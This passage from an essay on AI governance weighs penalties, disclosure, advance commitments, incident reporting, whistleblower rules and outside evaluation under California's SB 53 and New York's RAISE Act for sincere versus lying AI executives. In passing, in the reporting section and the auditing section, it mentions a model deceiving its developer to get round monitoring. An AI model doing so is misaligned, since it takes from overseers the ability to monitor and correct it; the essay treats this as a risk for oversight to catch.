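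Punishing false statements may also lead companies to say less. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought the penalty was good on balance as long as companies also had to make sufficiently detailed statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. But developers can redact these summaries to protect trade secrets or security, and a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague summary to a specific one that might prove wrong.

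Federal law could still displace the state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm DWT considers California's and New York's laws prime targets in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

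Neither draft appears to have become law. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and large developers have until January 1 to register with the state, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

If Congress adopted a duty of care and courts read it in the usual way, the courts would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have released the model. They could then find a company at fault for the release itself, whatever the company had said or believed about it.

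### Blame for a belief one had reason to check

A court can order a sincere company to pay without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame. Philosophers disagree about when a person is to blame for acting on a sincere but false belief.

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not read the medical journal that warned against it. He is doing his best when he treats the baby, but Smith traced any blame to his earlier failure to read the journal, which she called the "benighting act". An AI executive's benighting act might be cancelling a test, or sending safety reports to someone who never passes them on.

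A good answer to the objection that people can't choose their beliefs is that they can control some of what influences those beliefs. An executive can't become less confident just by deciding to, but she can decide who reports to her, whether bonuses depend on launch dates, and whether somebody has to argue for delay.

Another American philosopher, Gideon Rosen, used the same idea to argue for excusing most people. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), he accepted that a person is to blame for an ignorant act only if she is to blame for some earlier failure that led to it. But she may not have known that the earlier failure was wrong either. The executive who cancelled the test, for example, may sincerely have thought it a waste of money. We then have to look further back for a moment when she did something she knew was wrong. Such moments may be rare, and outsiders can seldom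 identify them.

The experiments on motivated reasoning are another reason to excuse her, because if almost anyone in her job would have become biased, her bias is weak evidence of bad character.

Safety researchers have a more practical reason for leniency: people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet, which makes it harder to find out why an accident happened. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) advise generally assuming that the people running a system acted in good faith and judged as well as they could with the information they had. This assumption is only a starting point, and the same article lists active concealment of risk among the conditions that lead to disasters.

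Rosen's argument seems too generous to AI executives in particular, because they have had plenty of warning. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that money could tempt it into a dangerous release. Someone who has publicly recognised a temptation can hardly claim they had no reason to check whether they were giving in to it.

But the experiments with the motorcycle lawsuit found that knowing about the bias does not remove it, so it is fairer to blame her for refusing precautions that would probably have caught the bias than for simply having a biased belief. If she sets up an independent review, gives it the evidence and follows its advice, she is not to blame when the review turns out to be wrong, but she is to blame if she relies on her own good intentions, even if the release goes well.

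Blame should also depend on how much a person could have changed what happened. The staff on call at OpenAI in June 2026 had to decide, with whatever information had reached them, whether to stop a test. The people who decided how much monitoring to pay for had more time and more choices.

### Remedies for liars and for believers

Because liars already know the truth, a remedy has to expose them or deter them from lying. People who sincerely hold a biased view need to see evidence they would not have looked for, or to leave the decision to someone who does not share their interest.

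| Remedy | Against a liar | Against a sincere but biased believer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false statements | Yes, if large and likely | Weakly |
| Disclosure of interests | Weakly | Weakly, and it can backfire |
| Commitments fixed in advance | Yes, if someone enforces them | Yes, if she cannot rewrite them |
| Safety staff outside the product chain | Partly | Yes |
| Fresh evidence for each release | Only if outsiders check it | Yes |
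| No-fault incident reporting | Weakly | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Only if a colleague disagrees |
| Outside evaluators with guaranteed access | Yes | Yes |

Penalties are poor at deterring sincere believers because they don't expect to pay. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would bring a $1 billion penalty. A liar who knows the risk expects to lose $100 million on average. An executive who has talked herself into thinking the chance is 1 per cent expects to lose only $10 million, so the penalty deters her a tenth as much. A penalty would deter her more if it were for something she could not be mistaken about, such as failing to run a required test.

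Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly, with suggestions from advisers who had looked more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the conflict was secret, and about $24 if the guessers knew about it. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, and they earned less than those who didn't know.

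The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, as a liar would. Or they may have felt that the guessers had been warned and could look after themselves, which is one way a sincere person could lower her standards. Either could happen at an AI company, although guessing about coins in a jar is very different from assessing safety. People already know that AI companies profit from releases, so disclosing this would add little. Disclosure is more promising for individuals who can give up the conflicting interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it if they could. An AI company can't stop selling its product, but an employee who reviews its releases could give up a bonus that depends on the launch date.

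Advance commitments are useful because people write them before they know which answer will be convenient. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and require it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But the developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. It can also loosen a limit just before a launch, as Anthropic did in May 2025. A stricter law might apply a loosened limit only to models whose training began after the change. That would stop convenient last-minute revisions, but would also bind companies to rules that turned out to be mistaken, unless someone outside the company could approve exceptions.

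Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules and accountability will be enough alone, because organisations drift even while following their rules. They want safety staff to report to people who are not responsible for launch dates, and to be able to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. This proposal fits the experiment on the company sale, in which answering to someone with a known preference seemed to bias people more than their pay did. The proposal would be less effective against a dishonest chief executive who could choose the head of safety. Safety staff who hold shares would also still profit from a launch.

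They also propose requiring companies to document each safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to someone outside the usual chain of command. They recommend a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine before a release that it has failed and work out why. This resembles the exercise that nearly closed the gap between plaintiffs and defendants, in which people listed the weaknesses of their own case. Written replies could also help against liars, because an executive who has answered a warning can't later claim she never received it. Kroll and colleagues dismiss talk of existential risk from AI but reach some similar conclusions. They favour senior safety roles and a culture that rewards "curmudgeons", but warn that companies can turn such measures into symbolic compliance.

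Barkett and colleagues would also require fresh evidence of safety for each more capable model, treating earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof". A company could still release a model in stages, but it would need positive evidence that the next stage was safe before moving to it. The absence of problems so far would not be enough. This would restore the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers were used to, which was to show that a launch was safe.

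Testing alone can't prove that a rare disaster won't happen. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails catastrophically less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million, they need about three million, and all the attempts have to resemble real use. A strict version of the rule could therefore amount to a ban. A workable version would have to accept other evidence, such as proof that the model's access is too limited for a failure to do much damage.

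### Reporting and whistleblowing

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition leaves out most near misses. Losing control of a model, for instance, counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without causing any injury, but only if its behaviour demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If NASA had reported only incidents that hurt someone, it would not have reported any of the O-ring damage before Challenger.

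Barkett and colleagues recommend a system closer to the one American pilots use, in which people can report mistakes anonymously and without blame. It suits sincere people, who may describe an odd result without thinking they are confessing to anything, but it would miss liars, who would not report. The aviation system generally protects pilots from penalties only for unintentional violations, and an AI version would need a similar limit so that people could not use it to excuse deliberate ones.

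Whistleblowers are more useful against liars than against sincere believers, because someone else in the company often knows what a liar is hiding. SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Once such an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

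Such laws don't help much when everyone shares the same mistaken belief, as nearly everyone at NASA did about foam strikes before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

### Outside evaluation in late 2026

Independent evaluators are the most promising remedy on the list because they can catch both a developer that hides a test result and one that honestly misreads it. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have the power to publish, funding that doesn't come from the developer, and access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents independently of airlines and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full.

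AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access, but evaluators still depend on the companies' permission. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. They described their investigation as "brief", NPR reports. On September 12 Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators wider access, and by November four organisations were working with OpenAI on its first embedded assessments. California and New York require large developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators and state how far evaluators were involved with each new model. Neither law gives evaluators a right to enter. A proposed successor to New York's act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to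 safety expert* (2026).

An evaluator who depends on a company for future invitations has a reason to judge it leniently. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, suggests how much this can matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't credit the central fund alone. The comparison with AI is also limited, because measuring pollution is much easier than judging whether a model will deceive its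 developer.

Central funding would leave some sources of capture in place. Most of the people best able to evaluate advanced models learned how by building them, and may hope to work for an AI company again. A government that licenses evaluators could also favour those who suit its politics. Publishing the evaluators' methods and letting more than one group examine the same model would help with both problems but make evaluation more expensive.

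The other main objection is delay. While a company waits, it loses revenue and its customers go without the model's help, which might include finding security flaws before criminals do. A less careful rival may also take the business. These losses are a good reason to start evaluation during training and to reserve the longest reviews for the most dangerous models. They are a weaker reason to let companies skip evaluation, since the developer would then decide how much delay its own product deserved.
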